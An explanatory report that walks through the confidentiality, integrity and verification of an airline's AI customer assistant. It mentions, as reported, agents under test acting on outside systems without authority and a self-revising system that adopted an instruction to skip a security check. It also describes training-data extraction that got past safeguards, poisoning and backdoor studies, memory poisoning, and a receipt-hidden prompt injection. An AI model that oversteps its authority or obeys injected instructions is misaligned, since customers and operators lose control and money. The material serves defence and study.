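The airline cannot use these results to estimate what fraction of failures two very reliable components would share, because average correlations on test questions are weak evidence about failures that occur once in 10,000 requests. But the results do make it unreasonable to assume that components fail independently merely because they use models from different companies. Components can also fail together because they rely on the same information. If a second model reviews the assistant's refunds using the same out-of-date policy page, it will probably approve the same wrong payments. A guard that reads the fare conditions in the booking database would reject them, unless the database is wrong as well.

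## Confidentiality: what an AI system can disclose

An airline that pays a wrong refund can ask for the money back, but it cannot make a stranger forget a passenger's illness. Suppose a passenger tells the airline's assistant that she has a lung disease and needs oxygen on her flight. Information like this can leak from four places:

- The model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can hold pieces of the training data. If the airline trains a model on old customer conversations, the model may repeat part of hers to someone else.
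- The current conversation includes any documents the assistant retrieves. If it retrieves the wrong booking, another customer may learn about the oxygen.
- Logs and memory outlast the conversation. The airline keeps transcripts to settle disputes and find faults, and it may let the assistant carry notes from one conversation to the next.
- The weights themselves are valuable and usually secret. A thief who copies them can question the model without limit, and the provider cannot see what he asks.

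### Why a model has no access control of its own

A booking database stores each passenger's record separately, so it can check who is asking before it returns one. A language model has no separate records to check access to, because training adjusts a shared set of weights for every example. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as nearly impossible to separate the knowledge meant for one class of user from the model's general abilities without damaging the model. A language model also mixes what it learned in training with what it reads during the conversation. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) therefore treats access control as a constraint on the model's output, whichever source the information came from.

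A developer can train a model to refuse questions about passengers' health, but a blanket refusal would also deny the passenger who asked for oxygen an answer about her own request. Refusal is also learned behaviour, so it is likely but not certain.

Researchers have tried to add the missing check. Some train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Others put private knowledge into adapters, small sets of extra weights that an operator can switch on and off. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, describe a system where a valid key switches on an adapter trained on the private data, while every other request goes to an adapter that hides personal details. In their tests on models of one to eight billion parameters, the system always chose the right adapter. However, it cannot stop an authorised person from misusing a key, and a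 stolen key works until the owner revokes it. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) states that distributing extra weights securely becomes impractical as the number of access levels grows. The airline might be able to maintain separate adapters for staff and the public, but probably not one for each passenger.

### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a passage if it gives that passage an unusually high probability because the passage was in its training data. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the passage.

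Large language models can disclose passages of their training text word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They had the model generate a large amount of text, selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and checked them with GPT-2's creators. More than 600 were exact copies of training text. One gave a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the copied passages appeared in only one training document. Many people had assumed that large models would leak very little, because they predicted new text almost as well as their training text. This was true of GPT-2 on average, but the average hid the passages it had memorised.

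The contact details were already public because someone had posted them online for a software project. Carlini and colleagues still count the details' reappearance as a privacy harm, because information shared for one purpose appeared in an unrelated context. They also point out that a model can output memorised text when nobody is attacking it. Later studies, summarised in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), found that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and the amount of context in the prompt.

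Commercial services add safeguards against reproducing training text, but these can fail. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four services in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after circumventing its safeguards. They did not need to circumvent safeguards to recover 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% before refusing to continue. Most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not a ranking of the services.

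These results are weak evidence about customer records. A famous novel probably appears many times in a model's training data, in whole or in quotations, whereas a customer's request for oxygen might appear once. The GPT-2 study is closer to the airline's problem because it found passages that appeared in only one document, but GPT-2 is a small, old model.

A match with the training data can also be a coincidence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They gave the language model OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 similar passages written after its training ended, and checked whether it continued each one exactly. For continuations of 10 tokens (words or parts of words), it succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages. They calculated a rate of 1.84% for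 passages it could not have been trained on. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. If the airline's model produces a correct six-character booking reference, it may have memorised the reference, but a long passage from a complaint letter would be much stronger evidence of memorisation.

Some memorised text is also too improbable to appear in practice. If a model has a 10^−21 chance of producing a passage on each attempt, it would need about 3 × 10^21 attempts to have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

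Their method limits false accusations of memorisation. A passage that fails the test may still be in the model, and a different prompt might bring it out. The method therefore suits a copyright dispute, where whoever alleges copying must prove it. It is less useful to an airline that wants to claim its model discloses nothing, because failed attempts at extraction give that claim only limited support.

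### Membership inference

Membership inference means determining whether a record was in a model's training data. It can reveal confidential information even if the attacker never sees the record's text. For example, if the airline trained a model only on conversations with passengers who have medical needs, anyone who could establish that a passenger's conversation was in the training data would learn that she has medical needs.

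The strongest methods compare the target model with many reference models, some trained with the record and some without it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and one billion parameters. They scored the attack by how often it ranked a text from the training data above a text from outside it, the same measure used for discrimination in confidence ratings. Guessing scores 50%. When the models were trained with one pass over an amount of data scaled to their size, the attack scored at most about 70%, and only 55% on the largest model.

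Repeated training on the same data made the models more vulnerable. The attack's score on a model with 140 million parameters rose from 57% after one pass through the data to 80% after ten. If the airline trains its model on the same customer conversations many times, the model may be more exposed than the one-pass results suggest. Commercial models are much larger than any in the study, so the exact percentages may not apply to them.

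Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between membership inference and extraction. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. Extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The airline would therefore have to test for both, because a model could pass one test and fail the other.

### Differential privacy

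Tests can find leaks but cannot prove that there are none. Differential privacy provides a mathematical limit on what a trained model can reveal about any one record. A training method *M* satisfies it if

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

*D* and *D′* are two sets of training data that differ in one record, such as the passenger's conversation. *M*(*D*) is the model trained on *D*, which varies because training includes random noise. *S* is any set of possible results, and P is probability. Epsilon (*ε*) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and a smaller value gives more privacy. Delta (*δ*) is a small extra allowance for cases in which the first limit fails. The inequality must hold for every such pair, with either set as *D*.

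Suppose *ε* = 1 and *δ* = 0, and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1 to 1, that the passenger's conversation was in the training data. Anything the observer learns from the trained model can multiply those odds by at most e, or about 2.72, which raises the probability to at most 2.72/(2.72 + 1), or 73%. An observer who started at 1% could reach only about 2.7%. At *ε* = 8, the observer who started at 50% could in principle reach 99.97%, so a model can be differentially private and still have a very weak guarantee.

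Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how much each example in a training batch can change the model's weights, then adding random noise to the batch's combined adjustment. The noise hides the contribution of any one example, but it also obscures some of what the model should learn.

Google trained a one-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of *ε* ≤ 2 and *δ* ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10. At *ε* = 2, ignoring *δ*, an observer who was 50% sure that a given example was in the training data could become at most 88% sure. Google tested the model on about a million samples of its training data and detected no memorisation, although it had detected some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

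The guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person or a document. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For seven copies, the limit on the odds grows from e^2 to e^14, or about 1.2 million, which is too high to be a practical limit. An airline would need a guarantee that covers everything one passenger has written.

VaultGemma also performs worse than ordinary models. It scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size, scored 39.8. Google judged VaultGemma comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

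Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that these models state more falsehoods than models trained without differential privacy. They had models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of claims from VaultGemma, a differentially private model, and 50.4% of those from Gemma 3, which is not. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2% and 51.9%. The two models differ in more than privacy, but a second experiment compared versions of a single model, GPT-J. After ordinary training on new articles about AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct. After private training with *ε* = 8, 31.6% were correct, about the same as before training.

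The noise appears to spread probability from correct words to incorrect ones. In a further experiment on GPT-2 with invented facts, the model learned none of them when trained at *ε* = 13 or below, even when each fact appeared 60 times in every pass through the data. A model that cannot learn the passenger's request cannot disclose it, but it also cannot answer her questions about it and may invent an answer. The assistant therefore has to look up her booking when she asks, and differential privacy in training does not protect what it looks up.

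### Controls outside the model

The airline can keep secrets away from the model or limit who has access to the system around it.

| Control | What it means for the assistant | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records out of training | Neither the airline nor its provider trains on customer conversations or bookings | Anything the assistant reads or stores in use |
| Permission checks before retrieval | The booking tool returns only what the logged-in customer may see | Details of other travellers on a shared booking |
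| Isolated processing | Other companies and the host's staff cannot read the assistant's working data | Anything the assistant includes in an answer |
| Limited retention | The airline deletes transcripts after 30 days | The last 30 days of transcripts, and any forgotten copies |
| Protection of weights | The provider restricts and monitors access to the model's weights | Training text that the model reproduces for ordinary users |

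Keeping records out of training works best against memorisation, because a model cannot memorise a record it was not trained on. Removing only the names and numbers is less effective, because software can miss some of them, and Shaaban and Elmahallawy cite an attack that reconstructs removed details. The airline also cannot control what its provider has collected from the web, which may include a passenger's own posts about her illness.

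Permission checks are the most important safeguard for this assistant because it reads bookings all day. The booking tool should take the customer's identity from her login and never from the model, which might supply the wrong name. If the tool refuses to return a stranger's booking, the model cannot leak it from the conversation. Telling the model to keep the booking secret offers much less protection. If every conversation contained a stranger's booking and the assistant disclosed something from it once in 10,000 requests, a million requests would lead to about 100 disclosures.

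*Permit* (2026) notes that such checks usually work on whole documents or fields and give little assurance about how the model uses what it receives. Suppose the passenger who needs oxygen is travelling with five colleagues on one booking. The tool could remove the medical field before showing the booking to a colleague. But if a free-text note explains that she must sit near the oxygen supply, the assistant could still reveal her condition when the colleague asks why their seats are apart. Malicious instructions can also make an assistant disclose what it has retrieved, as the next section explains.

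Logs can expose information that permission checks protect. The booking database may show the oxygen request only to the passenger and a few trained staff, while every engineer who investigates faults can read the transcript. Avižienis and colleagues include corrupt insiders among the intruders a system may face, so the airline should restrict access to transcripts as strictly as access to bookings. It should also keep each customer's stored notes separate. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that later versions of a system can inherit private information from stored interactions. If the airline trains its next model on old transcripts, deleting them afterwards will not remove what the model has learned.

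Deleting records after a set time limits how much can leak. At a million requests a year, a 30-day limit leaves about 82,000 requests in storage at any time. But if a passenger disputed a refund after two months, the airline would already have deleted the record of what the assistant told her. Staff would also have less data for measuring rare failures. Auditors need access to some of the same records, and the section on assurance cases discusses this conflict.

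The airline rents its model, so protecting the weights is mainly the provider's job. Training a large model involves many teams, so many people may have access to its weights unless the provider restricts access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving access only to people who need it, only for as long as they need it, and having a dedicated team monitor how they use it. It also recommends isolating the weights through encrypted processing. If the airline instead trained a published model on its own conversations, it would have to protect the new weights itself. Anyone who stole them could search them for passengers' secrets, bypassing the airline's login, permission checks and logs.

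## Integrity and security: alteration and attack

Integrity means the absence of improper alterations, which in dependability generally include accidental ones. A clerk who is allowed to cancel bookings and cancels the wrong one has damaged the integrity of the booking database. For security, Avižienis and colleagues narrow "improper" to "unauthorised". The clerk's mistake is then no longer an improper alteration, but a cancellation by a stranger still is.

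Someone could tamper with the airline's assistant long before a customer uses it. Its model was trained on text written by strangers, its software includes packages from public libraries, and it may keep notes that customers have influenced. An alteration to any of these can stay dormant until a particular request triggers it.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means deliberately inserting harmful examples into training data. Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, including attackers. Attackers often try to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests miss the backdoor.

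Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each of these documents had an ordinary opening, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. With three runs of each configuration, this made 72 models.

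The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers had each model continue 300 text openings, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of how improbable text is) of the results. An increase above 50 meant visible garbling. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so their number mattered far more than their share. This may be because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution by clean text.

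The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples in which it complied with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. This matters to an airline that fine-tunes a model on its customer conversations, because an attacker could open a few hundred chats, although he would control only his side of each one.

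Gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce faulty code or bypass safeguards. The study did not test whether its backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. An attacker must also get the documents into a developer's dataset, which Anthropic considers a greater obstacle than writing them.

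Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more harmful backdoor survives, one that makes an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poison, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor persisted. The most effective version worked at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of prompts with the smallest model and 93% with the largest, but a version with a different trigger did so on only 10.5% of prompts with the largest model. Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability and almost never misbehaved without the trigger.

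Hu and colleagues also tried the weaker trigger with 2,500 short documents, which together held about as much text as the 250 documents in the earlier study. The attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Planting a harmful action therefore seems harder than planting gibberish, though the two studies measured success differently.

It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used public web discussions to shift models' preferences between named alternatives. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. These models, like those of Hu and colleagues, are far smaller than commercial ones, so neither result shows how vulnerable a commercial model is.

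A drop in general quality is not a dependable warning of poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share *ε* of the training text and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, *Δ*. It approximately followed

*Δ* = *Cε*^*a*

They prove that *a* would be 2 under standard smoothness assumptions, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers and changed with the model's size and the length of training, so a developer would struggle to infer the amount of poison from a loss of quality. The experiments also used larger shares of poison than a backdoor needs.

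Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the documents before the developer inspects the data and the model. But a model's buyer usually has no access to the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026) evaluates four ways of drawing out a backdoor without that access. Some backdoors may be impossible to find. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a malicious trainer can plant such backdoors in one class of networks. That attacker controls the training itself, and so has much more power than someone who only posts documents online.

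### Signatures and provenance records

An airline that downloads a published model can check that nobody altered it on the way. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard method. The developer's software computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. It lists the hashes of the weights, settings and tokenizer, and signs the list with the developer's private key. The airline computes the hashes of its copy, compares them with the list and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If a single number in the weights has changed, the hashes will not match.

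An insider could alter a model between training and publication, so *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible and checking again just before loading the model. Developers often sign the weights but leave out the templates and settings around them, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026). Someone who changes a template can then alter the assistant's behaviour while the weights still pass the check. Signing the whole release and verifying it at the time of use prevents this.

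A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the signer signed, but not that they are sound. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned text and signs the result, the airline's check will succeed and the backdoor will still be there. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A developer can also sign a claim about the model, such as its score on a named test. The airline knows who made the claim and that nobody has changed it, but the claim could be false.

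A provenance record describes the sources and process that produced a file. Google (2023) proposed using one such format, SLSA, for models because a signature alone leaves some questions about them unanswered. But if an attacker has taken over the process, a malicious file can carry an accurate record. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that malicious packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript software, carried valid SLSA records in May 2026, in what it calls the first documented npm attack of its kind.

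Provenance records help only if someone compares them with what they should contain. In October 2026, an attacker released a malicious version of LiteLLM, a package that connects software to AI models and is normally downloaded about 23 million times a week. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the malicious version stole passwords and access keys and stayed on the main public library of Python software for 104 minutes. The attacker had used three engineers' accounts to change the release process, approve the release and delete records of the work. Approval by a second engineer gave no protection because the attacker controlled that account too. But one build record named a source whose spelling differed from the real project's by a hyphen, so an automatic comparison with the expected name could have rejected that build.

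The chain of records for training data is still incomplete. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes credentials that reveal tampering with datasets and models. But *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says that developers lack an efficient way to tie such records cryptographically to the resulting model. An airline that rents its model can check even less, because it never receives the weights. It has to rely on the provider, and tracking the model's probabilities would reveal only some alterations.

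### Memory and records

The assistant's memory changes while it is in use, so the airline cannot sign it once and reject every later version. Suppose a customer writes that the airline has promised to refund all her fares, and the assistant saves this as a note. A month later, the assistant reads the note and treats it as the airline's own promise. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites research in which attackers poisoned an agent's memory through queries alone, and recommends recording where each stored item came from and what authority it has. If the note were labelled as a customer's claim, a guard could require the assistant to check the fare conditions before acting on it.

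Harmful instructions can also outlast the version of the system that acquired them. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment on a system that revises its own instructions. Contaminated test tasks led it to add an instruction to skip a standard security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further development on clean tests. If the airline let its assistant revise its own instructions, reinstalling the model would not remove a harmful instruction. Staff would have to restore the instructions from before the contamination.

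Because the assistant has permission to change bookings, it puts their integrity at risk even when nobody attacks it. The airline can keep the old version of each booking and log every change together with the customer's request for it, so that staff can find and undo improper changes. The assistant should not be able to edit that log. In the LiteLLM case, investigators had less evidence because records had been deleted.

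*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes, citing OpenAI and Anthropic among others, that in 2026 agents being tested by AI laboratories acted on outside systems without authority. An agent can therefore breach integrity without an intruder, by exceeding the authority its owner gave it. The damage may also occur outside the boundary the owner had in mind. The airline's requirement protects its own customers' bookings, but the assistant may also have access to the systems of hotels and partner airlines, so the requirement should forbid unauthorised changes there too. The later section on law covers official responses to such incidents.

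### Why average reliability does not carry over

Security requires confidentiality, integrity and availability to hold against an attacker. A reliability figure is an average over the requests customers happen to make, whereas an attacker chooses which requests to send.

Suppose one input in a million makes the assistant pay a refund to the wrong account. If customers' requests are effectively random, there is a 90% chance that 100,000 requests will cause no wrong payments. An attacker trying random inputs would need about a million attempts on average, which would take about 28 hours at ten attempts a second.

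The attacker needs far fewer attempts if he can tell from the assistant's replies when he is getting closer. Suppose the harmful input must have the right combination of 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether it mentions a partner airline. There are about a million combinations (2^20), but if he can see from each reply whether his last change helped, he can settle the features one at a time, in about 20 attempts. Real systems seldom give such clear feedback, so the true number would usually be higher. Once he has found the input, he can send it repeatedly. The assistant may then fail on almost all his requests, while its failure rate for ordinary customers is still one in a million.

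For the same reason, blocking most attacks is not enough. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A security claim therefore has to specify the attacker's knowledge, access and number of attempts. The airline might claim that a logged-in customer with no inside help cannot obtain a stranger's booking in 10,000 attempts. It could then enforce that limit by suspending accounts that make too many suspicious requests, although an attacker with many accounts would get more attempts.

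An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes method to get around it. Evaluations that allow this have generally broken defences that had looked strong against fixed lists of known attacks. A good result on a fixed list may therefore show little more than that the defence works against the attacks on that list. Even an adaptive test covers only the attacks its testers had the skill and time to find. An attacker on a running service can also respond to each new defence, so the defender loses the advantage that Anthropic sees in poisoning. Proofs of robustness, covered in the next section, are meant to rule out failure for every input in a stated range.

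### Denial of service

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable to its legitimate users, often by giving it more work than it can handle. Agents are especially vulnerable because one message can set off many steps. Suppose the airline's servers can handle 100 model calls a second and an ordinary request needs two. An attacker would have to send 50 such requests a second to use all the capacity. If he finds a question that makes the assistant make 50 calls as it searches and retries, two requests a second are enough. The airline can limit the calls per request and per customer, but a low limit would also cut off passengers with complicated journeys.

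The gibberish backdoor is a denial-of-service attack that does not require a flood of requests. Anthropic gives the example of someone putting the trigger phrase on a website, which would make a poisoned model useless whenever it retrieves the page. As with other gibberish outages, a monitor that checks only whether the model replies would miss it.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in data that an AI system reads. Suppose the airline reimburses stranded passengers for hotels and lets the assistant read their receipts. One passenger uploads a receipt that contains an instruction to approve the maximum amount, written in white text on a white background. A clerk would see an ordinary receipt, but the assistant reads the instruction and may obey it. If it does, the passenger has used the assistant's authority to approve a payment he could not approve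 himself.

Conventional software can keep commands apart from data. For example, a database can accept a customer's name without ever running it as a command, whatever characters it contains. A language model instead receives the airline's instructions, the customer's message and the receipt as a single sequence of text. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to ignore orders in the data. But this is only learned behavior, so the model will sometimes follow those orders anyway, and an attacker can search for inputs that make it do so. The airline therefore should not rely on the model to decide whose instructions to follow.

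The victim may have done nothing unusual. If the assistant reads a hotel's web page to help a passenger, instructions on the page could make it cancel her flight or refuse to answer her. They could also make it disclose her booking, if it can access the booking and send information out, for example by email. Poisoning and injection can also be combined. In some of Hu and colleagues' tests, the trigger was in text that the agent read during an unrelated task.

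### Limiting what an attack can achieve

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the authority its task requires. Hu and colleagues recommend least privilege and human confirmation of high-risk actions because the attack succeeds only if the harmful command runs, whatever the trigger was. Checking commands is therefore more practical than searching all incoming text for triggers, especially when the trigger looks like ordinary text.

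Besides the existing limits on refund amounts and access to bookings, the airline can build the payment tool to refund only the card that paid for the ticket. An injected order to pay a stranger's card would then fail even if the model obeyed it. The passenger might still get his own fare back when he was not entitled to it, but that is a much smaller loss. The airline can also reduce the assistant's authority during a task. For example, once the assistant has read an outside web page, the payment tool could require a clerk's approval for any payment during the rest of the conversation.

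Another defence separates trusted from untrusted input. One model, which has no access to tools, reads the receipt and returns only the hotel's name, the date and the amount. A conventional program checks that the date is a date and the amount is a number below the limit, then passes both to the part of the system that can order payments. The hidden sentence never reaches that part, but it could still make the first model report $900 for a $90 room, so the airline has to verify the amount another way. The method works less well for letters of complaint, which are harder to reduce to a few fields.

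These restrictions make the assistant less useful. If it can refund only the original card, it cannot help a customer who has closed that account, and a clerk has to handle her case. An attacker may then try to deceive the clerk through the assistant, for instance by injecting text that makes it write a misleading summary. The approval screen should therefore show the fare, the payment card and the request directly from the airline's records, not only the assistant's summary of them.

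## Verification: checking a system against its specification

Most of the airline's defences rely on conventional programs that check amounts, dates and payment cards, and these programs can also have faults. Verification means showing that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification describes the right service. Bloomfield and Rushby note that verification, unlike validation, can in principle be perfectly accurate.

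### Three checks

Bloomfield and Rushby divide verification in conventional assurance into three checks, based on a scheme proposed for certifying civil aircraft in the United States.

*Intent* is the check that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. The airline requires human approval for any refund above $500. If a programmer specifies only that the payment tool must reject unapproved orders above $500, the assistant could pay a $900 refund without approval as two orders of $450. A reviewer comparing the specification with the requirement can find this gap and have the programmer apply the limit to the total refunded on each booking.

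*Correctness* is the check that the implementation meets the specification. Suppose the two $450 orders arrive at the same moment. The payment tool checks the booking for each one, finds no earlier refund, and pays both. Ordinary tests might never produce this timing, but a proof that the tool stays within the limit has to cover it.

*Innocuity* is the check that any part of the implementation that does not come from the requirements has no unacceptable effect. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a project that needs a few trigonometric functions but installs a whole software library to get them. If the payment tool's library can also send money to any bank account, staff should remove that function or show that nothing can call it.

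None of the three checks works for the assistant's language model. The intent check fails because the model has no exact specification to compare with the requirements. The correctness check fails because the model is opaque, so reviewers cannot trace a refund decision to a rule it implements. The innocuity check fails because nearly all of the model resembles the unused part of the library. The airline needs a model that can answer questions about its fares, but the model can also write poems, and the airline cannot remove that ability.

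### Local robustness

Researchers can still prove narrower properties of some learned models. The one they study most is local robustness, which means that every input within distance *ε* of an input *x* receives the same decision as *x*:

*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) whenever |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every *i*

Here *f* is the model's decision, and *xᵢ* is one of the numbers in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. An attacker may be able to change a model's decision by altering a photo so slightly that nobody notices. Testers can try thousands of altered photos, but a proof of local robustness covers every photo within the stated distance of the original.

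Suppose the airline uses a tiny neural network to decide whether a photographed receipt is clear enough to process. Its inputs are the photo's sharpness, *x*₁, and its glare, *x*₂, and its output is

*y* = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network accepts a photo when *y* exceeds 0.1. For a photo with *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.3, *y* is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the network accepts it.

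If each input can vary by up to 0.05, a verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, can calculate the range of each part of the formula. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 lies between 0 and 0.2. The output is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. This is above 0.1, which proves that the network accepts every photo in the range.

If each input can vary by 0.1, *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second ReLU gives a value between 0 and 0.3. The lower bound falls to 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.0, which is too low to prove that the network would accept every photo. It would, because the true minimum is 0.2. The bound is too low because it combines two situations that cannot occur together. The first ReLU gives 0.3 only when *x*₁ is 0.7, and the second only when *x*₁ is 0.9. Interval bounds are sound, meaning they never prove a false claim, but incomplete,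 meaning they can fail to prove a true one.

### Closing the gap

A branching method splits the range into pieces and calculates a bound for each. Cutting the range of *x*₁ in half raises the lower bound to 0.1 in both halves, which is still not enough because *y* has to exceed 0.1. Cutting the range into quarters raises the bound to 0.15 in each, which proves the decision.

An exact method can instead split the problem into cases by whether each ReLU's input is positive. Here *x*₁ − *x*₂ is always positive, so only the second ReLU needs two cases. If its input, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, is positive, then *y* = 1 − 2*x*₂, which is at least 0.2 because *x*₂ is at most 0.4. Otherwise, *x*₂ is at most 0.3, and *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0.4. The minimum is therefore exactly 0.2.

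Each uncertain ReLU can double the number of cases. Ten can give 1,024 cases, and 300 can give about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers can usually rule out most cases without examining them one by one, but the general problem is NP-hard, so researchers do not expect any method to be fast on every network.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. Over the range in the example, ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) is never more than 0.75(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.9). Substituting this into the formula gives

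*y* ≥ 0.25*x*₁ − 1.75*x*₂ + 0.675

The right-hand side is at least 0.15 over the whole range, which proves the decision without splitting. The bound is better because it keeps *x*₁ as a variable, so its two appearances partly cancel. The best current verifiers combine linear bounds like this with branching and run on graphics processors.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results announced in July 2026, which covered 13 tools and 24 main sets. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for proving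 the property or finding a valid counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main problems, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool that uses linear bounds without branching produced 544 proofs, although it returned results for fewer sets of problems. The table gives the winner's results on four of the sets.

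| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Limits on the turn advice for stated ranges of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Same class for all points around a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Robustness to tiny changes in every pixel | 123 | 0 | 77 |
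| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Robustness to changes in anything from one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft networks show how much verifiers have improved. Verifying a property of these networks originally took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition. The vision transformers have two or three layers and less than a thousandth as many parameters, but the winner could settle only 123 of their 200 problems. Transformers, the design that language models also use, contain more complicated operations than VGGNet16. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other tool proved more than 123. The problem set mostly leaves out cases with known counterexamples, so it is poor at exposing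 false proofs, and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other sets.

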